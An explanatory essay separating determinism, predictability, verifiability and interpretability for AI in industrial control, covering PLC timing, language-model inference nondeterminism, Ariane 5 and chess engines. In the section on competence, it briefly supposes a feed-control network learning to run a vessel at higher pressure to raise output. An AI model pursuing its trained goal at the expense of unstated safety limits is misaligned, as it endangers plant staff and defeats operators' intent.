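# Determinism, predictability, verifiability and interpretability as distinct properties of AI systems

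## The four properties and the argument that joins them

Determinism, predictability, verifiability and interpretability are four properties that engineers and policy writers look for in a computer system whose mistakes could hurt people. A deterministic system gives the same output whenever it gets the same input from the same starting state. The other three concern what people can foresee, prove and understand about a system. A system can have one of these properties and lack the others, but people who argue for safe, narrow AI often treat the four as one. They reason that because a program does a single job the same way every time, people can predict it, so they can check and understand it, and so it is safe. The distinction matters in industrial control, where AI has begun to help run physical processes and engineers have to justify their belief that a plant will not kill anyone.

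### The layers of an industrial control system

An industrial control system consists of the sensors, computers and actuators that run a physical process, such as oil refining or chemical production. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the system's basic unit, the control loop. A sensor measures a physical quantity, such as pressure, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set point, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, carries out the command, the process changes, and the sensor measures again.

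The controller nearest the process is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeatedly reads sensors, runs its program and sets actuators. Supervisory computers above it gather data from many loops, show operators the state of the plant and send new set points to the PLCs. Loops can therefore nest, with one setting the target that another holds. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

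Many chemical plants, refineries and nuclear plants have a safety instrumented system in addition to their ordinary control system. It has separate sensors, logic and actuators, used only to bring the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Each protective action against one hazard is called a safety function. Designers traditionally separated the two systems, physically and logically, so that a failure in ordinary control could not disable the protection. Some newer products let them communicate, but the safety system must still meet the international standard IEC 61511.

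AI can enter at any of these layers. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, describes the uses. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads. Predictive models at the supervisory layers look for early signs of equipment trouble and advise operators. Language models are mostly used in the business offices, on data exported from the plant. The agencies use "AI" broadly enough to include ladder logic (the diagram-like language of many PLC programs) and some safety instrumented systems, so a plant owner can infer very little about how a component behaves from the label alone.

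### A vessel that must stay below 3,000 kPa

A hypothetical plant has one reactor vessel. A liquid feed enters through a valve and reacts, giving off heat and gas. The pressure inside must stay below 3,000 kPa, roughly thirty times atmospheric pressure. A PLC adjusts the feed valve several times a second to hold the flow at its set point. At the supervisory layer, a trained neural network reads twenty sensors and updates the feed set point every minute to increase hourly output. The safety instrumented system has its own pressure sensor and its own shut-off valve on the feed line, which it closes at 2,800 kPa.

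A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training program adjusts these step by step to reduce the function's errors on example data. A large language model is a very large neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. It answers a written prompt by making such predictions repeatedly.

An engineer can ask four questions about the network that sets the feed:

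- Does it repeat? *Determinism* means that the same declared inputs and starting state always give the same output. Control engineers often use the word for a different property, timing determinism, which means that the system always responds within a fixed, known time.
- Can I foresee it? *Predictability* is how well a named observer can say in advance what the system will do, at the level of its exact action, the outcome, or only the limits it will stay within.
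- Can anyone prove a statement about it? *Verifiability* is whether someone can show, with feasible effort, that a stated property holds for every input that stated assumptions allow. The exact statement of what the system must or must not do is the specification.
- Can I understand it? *Interpretability* is how far a person can understand how the system produces its outputs.

Determinism differs from the other three properties because it does not depend on anyone's knowledge or effort. The feed network either gives the same output every time it receives the same readings or it doesn't. Whether someone can predict that output depends on who they are. The engineer with a copy of the network can run it on tomorrow's expected readings, while the operator at the screen can only go by experience.

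Safety is a different kind of property. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee report from the US National Academies, defines it in terms of risk, which combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. A system is safe when its risk is below the level society will tolerate in the setting where it is used. By this definition, the same network could be safe in one plant and unsafe in another, even with identical parameters.

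### The argument, step by step

Writers seldom spell the joined argument out. Written in full, with the premises it leaves unstated, it runs like this:

1. The system is narrow: it does one job, with a fixed list of inputs and a fixed list of things it can change.
2. The system is deterministic. *Further premise needed:* narrowness does not supply this. A controller with a single job may still draw random numbers, or depend on some stored value that nobody declared as an input.
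3. So it is predictable. *Further premise needed:* the observer knows which inputs are coming and can work out the response before the plant produces it.
4. So people can verify it. *Further premise needed:* someone has written an exact specification, and the inputs are few enough, or the program regular enough, for a proof to finish.
5. So people can understand it. *Further premise needed:* its workings are compact enough for a person to follow. A proof that the feed command never exceeds some limit need not explain why the network chose a particular command.
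6. So it is safe. *Further premise needed:* the specification captures what the real plant needs (checking this is called validation), the sensors and valves behave as the proof assumed, and the remaining risk is tolerable.

The argument is persuasive because, for some systems, the extra premises in steps 2 to 5 need almost no justification. The vessel's safety function, for example, closes the shut-off valve if the pressure reaches 2,800 kPa. It responds the same way to the same reading every time, anyone who knows the pressure can predict what it will do, a short proof covers every possible reading, and a new operator can understand it in a minute. An engineer who has spent a career with logic like this has always seen the four properties together and has had little reason to separate them.

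The four properties go together here because the rule is tiny; determinism has little to do with it. The feed network, with its twenty sensor readings and, say, a hundred thousand parameters, can also give the same output every time for the same input, but that doesn't establish whether it is predictable, verifiable or interpretable.

Even for the tiny rule, the last step takes work, because no property of the logic can show whether the shut-off valve will stick or whether 2,800 kPa is the right threshold. The liquid already in the vessel may keep reacting after the feed stops and push the pressure higher, in which case the threshold was wrong.

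### Where real texts run the properties together

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for the US Department of Defense to collect arguments and evidence that a system containing AI will do its job without unacceptable risk. Its short paragraph on complexity and unpredictability is a clear example of an argument that involves all four properties. According to the paper, modern networks are black boxes, which makes their behaviour hard to predict, and small changes in the input can produce chaotic changes in the output. This unpredictability complicates verification, "unlike deterministic software", because testers cannot try every condition or easily reason about correctness.

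A trained network with fixed parameters can be deterministic even if small changes in its input cause large changes in its output. A function can be very steep and still return the same value every time for the same input.

Testers don't try every condition of ordinary software either, except in very small programs. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible input pairs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. Engineers trust such a routine because they can read its structure and reason about whole classes of input at once. Kapusta and colleagues are right that such reasoning is much harder for a large network, but they attribute the difference to determinism when it comes from structure and size.

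The paragraph is also less precise than the rest of the paper. Elsewhere, Kapusta and colleagues discuss explainability under its own heading, and only as one method for controlling some risks and diagnosing failures. They also discuss systems that keep learning after deployment separately. Repeatability is a real concern for those systems, since the same sensor readings may produce a different command next month because the parameters, which are part of the starting state, have changed.

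In Automation World's *Not That Kind of AI… Exploring the Opportunities with Automation Intelligence*, two employees of Rockwell Automation, a vendor, argue that many early machine-learning projects in factories failed because the algorithms suited "probabilistic" internet behaviour and not "deterministic industrial environments requiring safety, physical validity, and repeatable results". Here "deterministic" describes the plant rather than the program. But a plant is not deterministic in any sense that an engineer could rely on, because feed quality varies, sensors drift and valves wear. The plant needs control that copes with this variation, and a controller that repeats its outputs exactly may cope badly.

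Their remedy, which is to apply engineering constraints to the AI's inputs and outputs, is more sensible than their diagnosis. They give the example of a car's speed, which can be checked against the posted limit, the distance to the car ahead and the limits of the engine. These constraints don't remove any randomness inside the AI, but they narrow the range of answers that can reach the machine. This makes the limits of the output more predictable without requiring the output to be repeatable.

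CISA and its partner agencies distinguish some of these properties. They note that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same prompt does not always produce the same response. But they advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in a plant because the models are unreliable, and in particular because they produce plausible falsehoods. Switching off the randomness would not remove that problem. The agencies are less careful about interpretability. They call transparency critical for safety, then concede that nobody knows whether current explanation tools would be adequate for industrial plants. Together, these statements imply that no opaque model can yet support a safety claim. That seems too strong, because a simple limit on the feed valve works whether or not anyone understands the network behind it.

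The National Academies committee is the most careful of these sources. It lists the difficulties of machine learning separately: errors on new inputs, inputs unlike the training data, trouble detecting such inputs, internals that people cannot read, and vulnerability to deliberately altered inputs. When the committee calls machine learning "inherently statistical", it means that training rarely removes every error on the examples and does not guarantee correct results on new cases. The phrase does not refer to randomness, and a network can make the same mistakes every time it is given the same inputs.

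### Aguirre's Tool AI proposal

The best case for narrow, controllable AI does not depend on conflating the four properties. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. In his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that humanity should build "Tool AI" instead of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. He defines the distinction in the chapter *Engineering the future* using three features: autonomy, generality and capability. He would avoid systems that are strong in all three. He considers systems strong in two useful but risky, requiring major effort to manage, and those strong in only one the least troubling. His example of high capability alone is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, which he calls "capable but narrow and very controllable".

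AlphaGo shows one sense in which a system can be controllable without being predictable. Its developers could not foresee its moves, just as developers of strong chess engines cannot foresee theirs, but they knew that it would output a legal Go move and that they could turn it off.

Aguirre then says that control requires people to stay closely involved in what the system does and to keep the key decisions. Where the system acts by itself, guarantees must limit the scope of its action. A guarantee consists of a probability for an event and a reason to believe that number. Aguirre points out that other safety-critical industries already publish expected failure rates together with the argument behind them. For the vessel, a guarantee might put the chance of passing 3,000 kPa at less than one in ten thousand per year and include the evidence for that figure.

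This definition does not require determinism, since a controller that draws random numbers could meet it if something reliable limited its commands. Determinism is not enough to meet it either, because a perfectly repeatable controller would fail if nobody could say how often its errors led to high pressure. The parts need not all be readable, since Aguirre allows black boxes as components of a larger system, provided people can monitor and understand how the parts work together. In the essay's short online version, Aguirre is less guarded and asks how anyone can trust an organisation to control systems it "can't predict or understand", which suggests that control requires both prediction and understanding.

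Supporters of the proposal sometimes omit its caveats. Tools are not inherently safe, and Aguirre's comparison is between a chainsaw and a pet tiger. Narrow systems can also have weaknesses in unusual cases. According to a footnote on self-driving cars, driving is nominally a narrow task, but doing it reliably enough requires extensive knowledge of the world. The feed network may have the same problem. It outputs only a single number, but choosing that number well when a contaminated batch arrives may require knowledge of chemistry that was never in its training data, and a wrong number can overpressure the vessel.

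Aguirre mainly hopes for formal proof, in which someone writes a program with a stated property, such as that a person can always shut it down, and proves mathematically that the property holds. In March 2025 Aguirre thought this feasible for quite short programs and simple properties, and expected AI-powered proof software to extend it to much more complex programs, including the wrappers around an AI system and perhaps the AI itself. The 2026 essay series *A Better Path for AI*, which Aguirre discusses in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*, proposes keeping purpose-built tools under human control and adding liability, limits on access and guardrails external to the system. For the vessel, an external guardrail could simply be a cap on the feed set point, enforced in the PLC. An engineer could prove that the cap holds without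 examining the network's internals, but could not prove from the PLC program alone that the cap keeps the pressure below 3,000 kPa.

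## Determinism: the same input gives the same output

Calling a controller deterministic assumes a definition of its input. In *Determinism*, the computer scientist Edward Lee (2021) argues that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that a model can gain or lose it when someone redefines its inputs or behaviour.

Suppose the supplier of the vessel's feed network adds a small random change to each set point, to learn how the plant responds. An engineer who lists only the twenty sensor readings as inputs will see the same readings lead to different set points and call the controller nondeterministic. But the computer probably gets its random numbers from a formula that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that only looks random. Once the engineer counts the seed and the current place in the sequence as part of the starting state, the same controller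 is deterministic. *Generalised Dining Philosophers as Feedback Control* (2018) applies the same idea formally to a model of a philosopher who may stay in one state or switch to the next. It turns that free choice into an extra yes-or-no input and proves that the resulting deterministic model behaves the same way as the original.

Almost any system is deterministic if enough things are counted as its inputs, so calling a system deterministic is useful only when someone can record those inputs and set them again. Some inputs are easy to miss. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that a standard template for the language model Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into every prompt. When their test runs continued past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts produced diverging answers that looked like a hardware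 effect.

Engineers also mean different things by "the same output". Bit-for-bit repetition means that every bit of the output matches whenever all the inputs and the starting state match. Repetition from one user's point of view is harder to achieve, because only the inputs that user controls count as inputs, and nothing else the machine is doing must affect the answer. Timing determinism concerns only when the answer arrives.

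### The PLC scan cycle

Engineers call one pass through a PLC's loop a scan cycle. As *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026) explains, the PLC first copies all its input readings into memory, and the program works only from that fixed copy, so the pressure reading cannot change halfway through a calculation. One cycle typically takes 1 to 100 milliseconds.

The cycle also sets the worst-case response time. In the Siemens manual *Cycle and response times* (2018), each cycle begins by writing out the results of the previous one, then reads the inputs, then runs the program. Suppose the vessel's safety function runs on a PLC with a 20 ms cycle. If the pressure passes 2,800 kPa just after the PLC has read its inputs, the PLC doesn't read them again for nearly 20 ms. It then runs the program and sends the command to close the valve at the start of the following cycle, another 20 ms later. The worst case is therefore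 about two cycles, or 40 ms, plus the delays in the sensor, the wiring modules and the valve.

That figure depends on the cycle staying at 20 ms. According to *Cycle and response times*, reserving half the processor's time for network communication can double the cycle, and reserving a fifth lengthens it by a factor of 1.25. If a cycle exceeds the controller's maximum cycle time, the controller calls an error routine. According to the manual, it stops if no such routine is loaded or if the cycle is still unfinished after a second maximum period. By contrast, *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) finds that nothing in the open-source PLC runtime Beremiz keeps the cycle within the limits that a timing proof assumes. In a test with a deliberately irregular clock, the real response time exceeded the proved limit by the length of the cycle's overrun.

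Engineers therefore need an upper limit on how long the program can run. They could time it on typical inputs and add a margin to the slowest result, for example 20%, but TUHH's *Overview on Static Timing Analysis* calls this highly unsafe because the chosen inputs may not include the slowest case. They can instead work out a limit from the program's structure.

A program can have either kind of determinism without the other. A routine that repeats a calculation until the answer stops changing may give the same answer to the same readings every time, yet miss its deadline because some readings need five rounds and others need five thousand. A routine that adds a random number to the valve command and always finishes within 2 ms has timing determinism, but it can give different commands for the same readings.

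A PLC timer can act after the same number of scans on every run and still be late. *K-ESBMC* (2026) uses the standard model, in which a timer counts whole scans, so a ten-second timer on a 20 ms cycle acts after 500 scans. *ESBMC-PLC* notes that the runtime OpenPLC v3 never reads a real clock and instead adds the planned interval after each scan. If every scan took 25 ms, the timer would still act after exactly 500 scans, but 2.5 seconds late.

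### Why a language model's answer can change at temperature zero

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours high scores. At temperature T, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to e<sup>z/T</sup>. With only two tokens, scored 2 and 1, the software draws the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% of the time at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software picks the token with the highest score.

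The same prompt often gives different answers even at that point, when no random draw is left and people reasonably expect the same answer. The scores themselves change slightly from run to run. Fixing the seed doesn't help because, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the randomness of the draw.

They change because of how computers add. A floating-point number, the usual format for fractions, keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and the computer rounds after every addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

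- (0.1 + 10<sup>20</sup>) − 10<sup>20</sup> = 0
- 0.1 + (10<sup>20</sup> − 10<sup>20</sup>) = 0.1

In the top line, the 0.1 is lost when the computer adds it to such a large number. In ordinary arithmetic, the grouping doesn't change the result.

A server can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute this to the scheduling of parallel threads on the graphics processor (GPU). Thinking Machines Lab quotes that explanation and calls it incomplete. Thread timing does make some programs vary, such as multi-threaded chess engines, but the operations that a language model normally uses to produce text don't depend on which thread finishes first. The company multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time.

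It instead attributes the differences to the size of the batch. A server processes waiting requests together because this uses GPUs far more efficiently. When the batch is large, each GPU core can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. When the batch is small, many cores would sit idle, so the software splits each long sum among several cores and combines the partial sums. This can change the total because of rounding. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding. If one core adds 1,000 + 4 while another adds 4 + 4, the partial sums are 1,000 and 8, and the total rounds to 1,010. The number of other people using the server therefore changes the arithmetic on one person's request.

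Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of their sub-networks. Each sub-network has limited capacity, so other users' tokens can affect a given token more directly, by influencing which sub-networks process it, as *DiFR* (2025) describes.

A tiny difference in the scores matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one pair of runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On the other, it gave them 46.64% and 46.65%, so it chose "have" instead. The model then continues from a different word. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and again on a busy server. The two answers to each request typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first different token, most had almost nothing in common.

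### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

The company then replaced the three operations that add up long lists of numbers with "batch-invariant" versions, which add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The company measured the slowdown on a smaller model, where 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the normal software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after some tuning.

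Thinking Machines Lab says the original server was deterministic in the sense that exactly the same set of requests would always produce the same set of answers. An operator who logged every request could in principle replay them and reproduce a whole day's answers. But a single user's answers also depend on other people's requests, which vary and which nobody can specify as part of that user's input.

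This source of variation disappears if the vessel's feed network runs alone on its own computer, because the batch always contains one set of readings. It could return if the supplier hosted the network on a shared server. Even then, rounding differences would usually move the set point by less than the valve can respond to, and a proof that treats the network's arithmetic as exact does not account for them. Rounding would matter more for a language model in the same job, because the model has to choose between words, and a small difference could change its choice when "raise" and "lower" are nearly tied.

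### How much answers vary, and what repetition costs

Yuan and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) measured the effect on reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They ran each model at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In the common 16-bit format BF16, one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups. The competition has only 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points. On the MATH500 benchmark, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was about one point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere in the text.

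With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% of the answers diverged. Extra digits make a flipped token less likely, but they don't guarantee identical bits. Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast to get 32-bit arithmetic with less memory. When Cooper and colleagues tested it on seven calculations, none gave identical bits on all three generations of GPU. Their own method fixes the order of every addition in a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic, and all seven calculations gave identical bits on all three generations.

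The slowdown from making answers repeatable has shrunk quickly in 2026. In January, Gond and colleagues found that when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, the serving program SGLang slowed from 931 tokens a second to 415 for all eleven. They proposed generating text the fast way, then rechecking short stretches in a batch of fixed shape and discarding anything that didn't match. In August, *CoRun* (2026) reported that batch-invariant operations could cut a server's throughput by up to 74%. By November, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, had produced batch-invariant answers from two large models in 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program. They also found that under SGLang's standard settings, a change in server load alone altered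 the answer to 33 of 1,319 school-level mathematics problems.

A setting with "deterministic" in its name is weak evidence that the same input will give the same output, though. Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse stored results from an earlier request. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) changed each of these in turn. With Llama3.1-8B, three of the four deterministic configurations they tried in vLLM and SGLang matched in every comparison, but with Gemma3-4B all four failed some comparisons of every type. They then wrote a formal definition of deterministic inference and built a server, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that it meets the definition under stated assumptions. The server matched in all 5,488 comparisons, though it runs slower than the ordinary modes.

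### What determinism is good for

The main benefit of determinism is that a test result stays valid. If the feed network gave a safe set point from a set of readings on Monday, it will give the same set point from the same readings on Friday, as long as the starting state is the same. For a PLC program, *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) lists what a tester has to fix: the sequence of inputs, the initial state, the passage of time and the scans to compare.

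Determinism also makes it easier to see what an update changed. Suppose the supplier sends a retrained feed network. The engineer can run both versions on last month's sensor log and list every minute at which the set points differ. If each version always gives the same output for the same input, every difference comes from the retraining. Cooper and colleagues give the same reason for wanting repeatable language models in software testing, and add that banks, hospitals and law firms may have to reproduce an exact response for an auditor.

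After an accident, investigators can run the recorded readings through the controller again and reproduce the command that caused it. This replays only the controller, not the plant. If a new version of the network would have set a lower feed at 10:14, it would have received different readings from 10:15 onwards than those in the log, so the engineer needs a simulation of the vessel to test it beyond that point.

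### Ariane 5: a failure that repeated exactly

Qin and colleagues point out that a system can satisfy their definition and still produce the wrong output. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, on 4 June 1996, is a well-known example. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the cause to two units that measured the rocket's attitude and movement. The units had identical hardware and software, and one ran as a backup for the other.

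The software came almost unchanged from the earlier Ariane 4. One routine, useful only before lift-off, kept running for about 40 seconds afterwards. It converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, so the number was too large, and the unit shut itself down as its specification required. The backup had already stopped for the same reason, no more than 72 milliseconds earlier. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions.

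Timing also contributed to this. The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, partly to keep the processor's load below 80%. They believed physical limits or a wide margin made the other three safe. Nobody checked that belief against the new rocket's trajectory, which the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

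Determinism helped the investigators, though it had not prevented the rocket's failure. The Inquiry Board could reproduce the events inside the units by simulation and so establish the cause beyond reasonable doubt.

Safety engineers would call this a systematic failure. The international standard IEC 61508 defines one as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause" that only a change to the design, the procedures or something similar can remove (Electropedia, *systematic failure*, 2014). The same standard defines a random hardware failure as one that happens at a random time because a part has degraded (Lundteigen and Rausand, *Failures and Failure Classification*).

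A backup works well against random failures. If each of two pressure sensors on the vessel fails on 1% of demands, and the failures are independent, both fail on 0.01%. But if two computers run the same program, and 1% of demands trigger a bug in it, both fail on that 1%, so the second computer gives no protection against the bug. The Inquiry Board criticised the Ariane programme for designing its error handling around random hardware failures, which is why the units shut down and relied on the backup.

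Systematic failures are also harder to quantify. According to a note in the standard, quoted in the mailing-list thread *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can quantify rates of random hardware failure with reasonable accuracy, but not rates of systematic failure, because the events that lead to it are hard to predict. The bug in the Ariane software was certain to appear once the number grew large enough, but Ariane 4's flights didn't show when that would happen.

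### A random test with a known error rate

A procedure can also be random and have an error rate that anyone can calculate. The Miller–Rabin test, which cryptographic software uses to find large prime numbers, works like this for an odd number n:

1. Write n − 1 as 2<sup>s</sup> × d, where d is odd.
2. Pick a random whole number a, called the base, between 1 and n − 1.
3. Compute the remainder when n divides a<sup>d</sup>. Square that remainder up to s − 1 times, reducing it to a remainder again each time.
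4. If the first remainder is 1, or if n − 1 appears anywhere in the list, n passes this round. Otherwise n is definitely not prime.

A prime number passes every round, but a composite (non-prime) number can also pass a round by luck. Mathematicians have proved that this happens for at most a quarter of the possible bases. The chance that a composite number passes k rounds with independently chosen bases is therefore at most 4<sup>−k</sup>, which is below one in a million for ten rounds and below one in a trillion for twenty. This limit holds for every composite number, even one picked by an attacker, as long as the attacker can't predict the bases.

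Suppose a programmer removes the randomness and always uses 2 as the base. The number 2,047 is 23 × 89, but it passes the test because 2<sup>11</sup> is 2,048, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2,047, and so does 2<sup>1023</sup>. This version of the test is repeatable, so it will report 2,047 as prime on every run and on every backup computer. The random version would soon catch the mistake, since 2,047 passes with only 242 of the 2,046 possible bases. A programmer who wants to replay the random version can record the bases it uses.

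The tight limit comes from a theorem about composite numbers, not from randomness alone. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for the answers a language model samples.

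## Predictability: what an observer can know in advance

Even an engineer with a copy of the vessel's feed network can foresee the next set point only if the readings have come in and the copy finishes before the valve moves. Predictability therefore depends on the observer's time and equipment as well as their knowledge. It also depends on the level of the prediction, as these examples show:

| Level | Feed network | Chess program |
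|---|---|---|
| Exact action | The next set point will be 412 litres an hour. | It will move its knight to f5. |
| Outcome | The plant will make more product this week than last week. | It will win. |
| Limits | The set point will never exceed the cap. | It will make a legal move. |

An observer can fail completely to predict a system at one level and predict it very well at another. Chess programs are a clear example, because every game has a definite result and the best programs now play far better than the people watching them.

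### How a chess program chooses its moves

The FAQ for Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, describes the program's two main parts. The search tries Stockfish's possible moves, the opponent's replies, Stockfish's replies to those, and so on. The evaluation scores each resulting position, on a scale where 1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning. To choose a move, Stockfish works backwards from the last positions it reached, assuming that each side will pick the move with the best score for itself.

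Trying every move would take far too long. With 30 moves available at each turn, looking 50 half-moves ahead would mean examining 30<sup>50</sup> positions, a 74-digit number. Stockfish therefore drops most moves early and looks further along the ones that seem important. At that depth, version 15.1 effectively follows about 1.5 moves per turn, or roughly 640 million positions in total. It can examine several million a second, according to *706.stockfish_r*, SPEC's description of a computer speed test that uses the program.

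With one thread (a single sequence of instructions) and a fixed number of positions to search, Stockfish plays the same move every time. Its developers added an automatic check for this in January 2017, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20170109-0930* (2017). But Stockfish stores its analysis of positions in a memory table for reuse, and changing only the table's size can change the move, because a smaller table loses old entries sooner and the search then takes a different course. In amchess's forum thread *Stockfish randomicity* (2023), another user calls this "a kind of fake determinism". Stockfish is still deterministic if the table size counts as part of the starting state.

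A chess engine such as Stockfish usually stops giving repeatable results when it runs on several threads. The threads share a hash table, and what one thread finds there depends on which others wrote to it first. In the forum post *arm 1 cpu 1 thread and stockfish nondeterministic*, the user stavros describes playing the same first seven moves many times on an old phone. Stockfish gave identical replies each time with one thread, but its evaluations varied with two.

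In the forum thread *Crafty 25.6 search stability* (2020), Peter Osterlund described removing this variation from the chess program Texel by making its threads take turns at the shared table in a fixed order. Four threads then examined exactly 14,225,843 positions to reach a depth of 18 half-moves in every run, and only the running time changed. Normally, a second thread raised Texel's rating by 82 Elo points, which means scoring about 62% against the single-threaded version. With turn-taking, the gain fell to 19 points, or about 53%. Even then, Texel wouldn't repeat its moves in a real game, because a clock stops the search and the computer examines a slightly different number of positions each time. Osterlund notes that the same is true of almost all single-threaded programs.

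A human opponent can't work out Stockfish's moves in advance under any of these settings. Someone who has already played the same game against the same single-threaded set-up can predict the replies from memory, as stavros could have done, but only until the first new move.

A person playing chess against Stockfish can be almost certain of losing. According to its FAQ, Stockfish is so much stronger than humans that nobody can properly measure the gap, because a person would first have to win or draw at least a few games. This prediction depends on the opponent, since two top programs draw nearly every game when they start from a balanced position.

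The opponent can also be sure that the moves will be legal. Their legality depends on a small part of the program that lists the legal moves, and developers can test this part separately by counting the move sequences it produces. From the starting position there are 20 possible sequences of one half-move, 400 of two and 8,902 of three, and a program that gets a different total has a bug. Stockfish's 2017 tests included such counts.

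### Vingean uncertainty

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell replied that Vinge couldn't write it and neither could anyone else. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on a website about AI alignment and mathematics, turns this difficulty into an argument about Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997:

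1. Suppose you could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position.
2. You could then play as well as Deep Blue, by making that move yourself.
3. You can't play as well as Deep Blue, so you can't predict all its moves.

Deep Blue played chess better than its programmers did, so they could not always predict its moves. They still knew how it chose between moves, and they could expect it to win. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this combination of less confidence about a system's actions and more confidence about their result.

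Arbital then describes another player, RandomBlue, to show that these two kinds of confidence are separate. You write down the probability of each move Deep Blue might make next, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using your probabilities. You are exactly as unsure about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's. But if Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to do worse in the game, because it has probably found something you missed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, you should expect to do better, because it has probably landed on a bad move by chance.

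The argument is sound for someone who claims to foresee every move, but it doesn't apply to each move separately. If Deep Blue's queen is under attack and only one square saves it, a club player will probably guess the move. They might foresee half the moves in a game and still lose because of the other half. Arbital also makes an exception for very simple, closed domains where people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses.

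Predictability also depends on the observer's resources. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to predictions "without machine aid". A reader objects in the comments that a person could carry out all of Deep Blue's computations on paper, while admitting that this would take far too long. The reader is right that nothing in the program makes prediction impossible. An engineer who runs a second copy of Stockfish, with the same settings and a fixed number of positions to search, can foresee every move, but could also use that copy to play as well as Stockfish, as the argument implies. The argument therefore applies only to an observer who, even with all their tools, plays worse than the program.

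Expecting a win requires its own evidence, such as a record of past games and knowledge of how the program scores positions. That expectation also covers only the result the builders aimed for. The supplier trained the vessel's feed network to increase hourly output, so an operator who trusts its competence can expect output to rise. But if that goal leaves out pressure, a more competent network might learn that the vessel produces more at 2,700 kPa than at 2,400.

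### Competence, sensitivity and size

Deep Blue is hard to predict partly because it is better at chess than the observer. A system can also be hard to predict because small differences have large effects, or because it does too much arithmetic for a person to follow.

The logistic map is a standard example of sensitivity to small differences. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and produces the next number by multiplying x by 1 − x and then by a constant r. When r is 4, a starting value of 0.2 gives 0.64, then 0.9216, then about 0.289. The rule is deterministic and takes seconds to apply.

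Suppose an observer knows the starting value to within 10<sup>−10</sup>. The error roughly doubles at each step, so after 33 steps it has grown by a factor of 2<sup>33</sup>, or about 8.6 billion, to about 0.86. That is nearly as wide as the whole range, so the forecast is worthless. The error grows this way because each step doubles an angle, along with any error in it. Any x between 0 and 1 can be written as sin<sup>2</sup>θ for some angle θ, and the next value, 4x(1 − x), is then 4 sin<sup>2</sup>θ cos<sup>2</sup>θ, which equals sin<sup>2</sup>(2θ). Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely extends the forecast by only three or four steps.

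Other predictions about the same process are easy, even for an observer who can't forecast step 40. The value always stays between 0 and 1, and for almost every starting value it spends a third of its steps below 0.25 in the long run.

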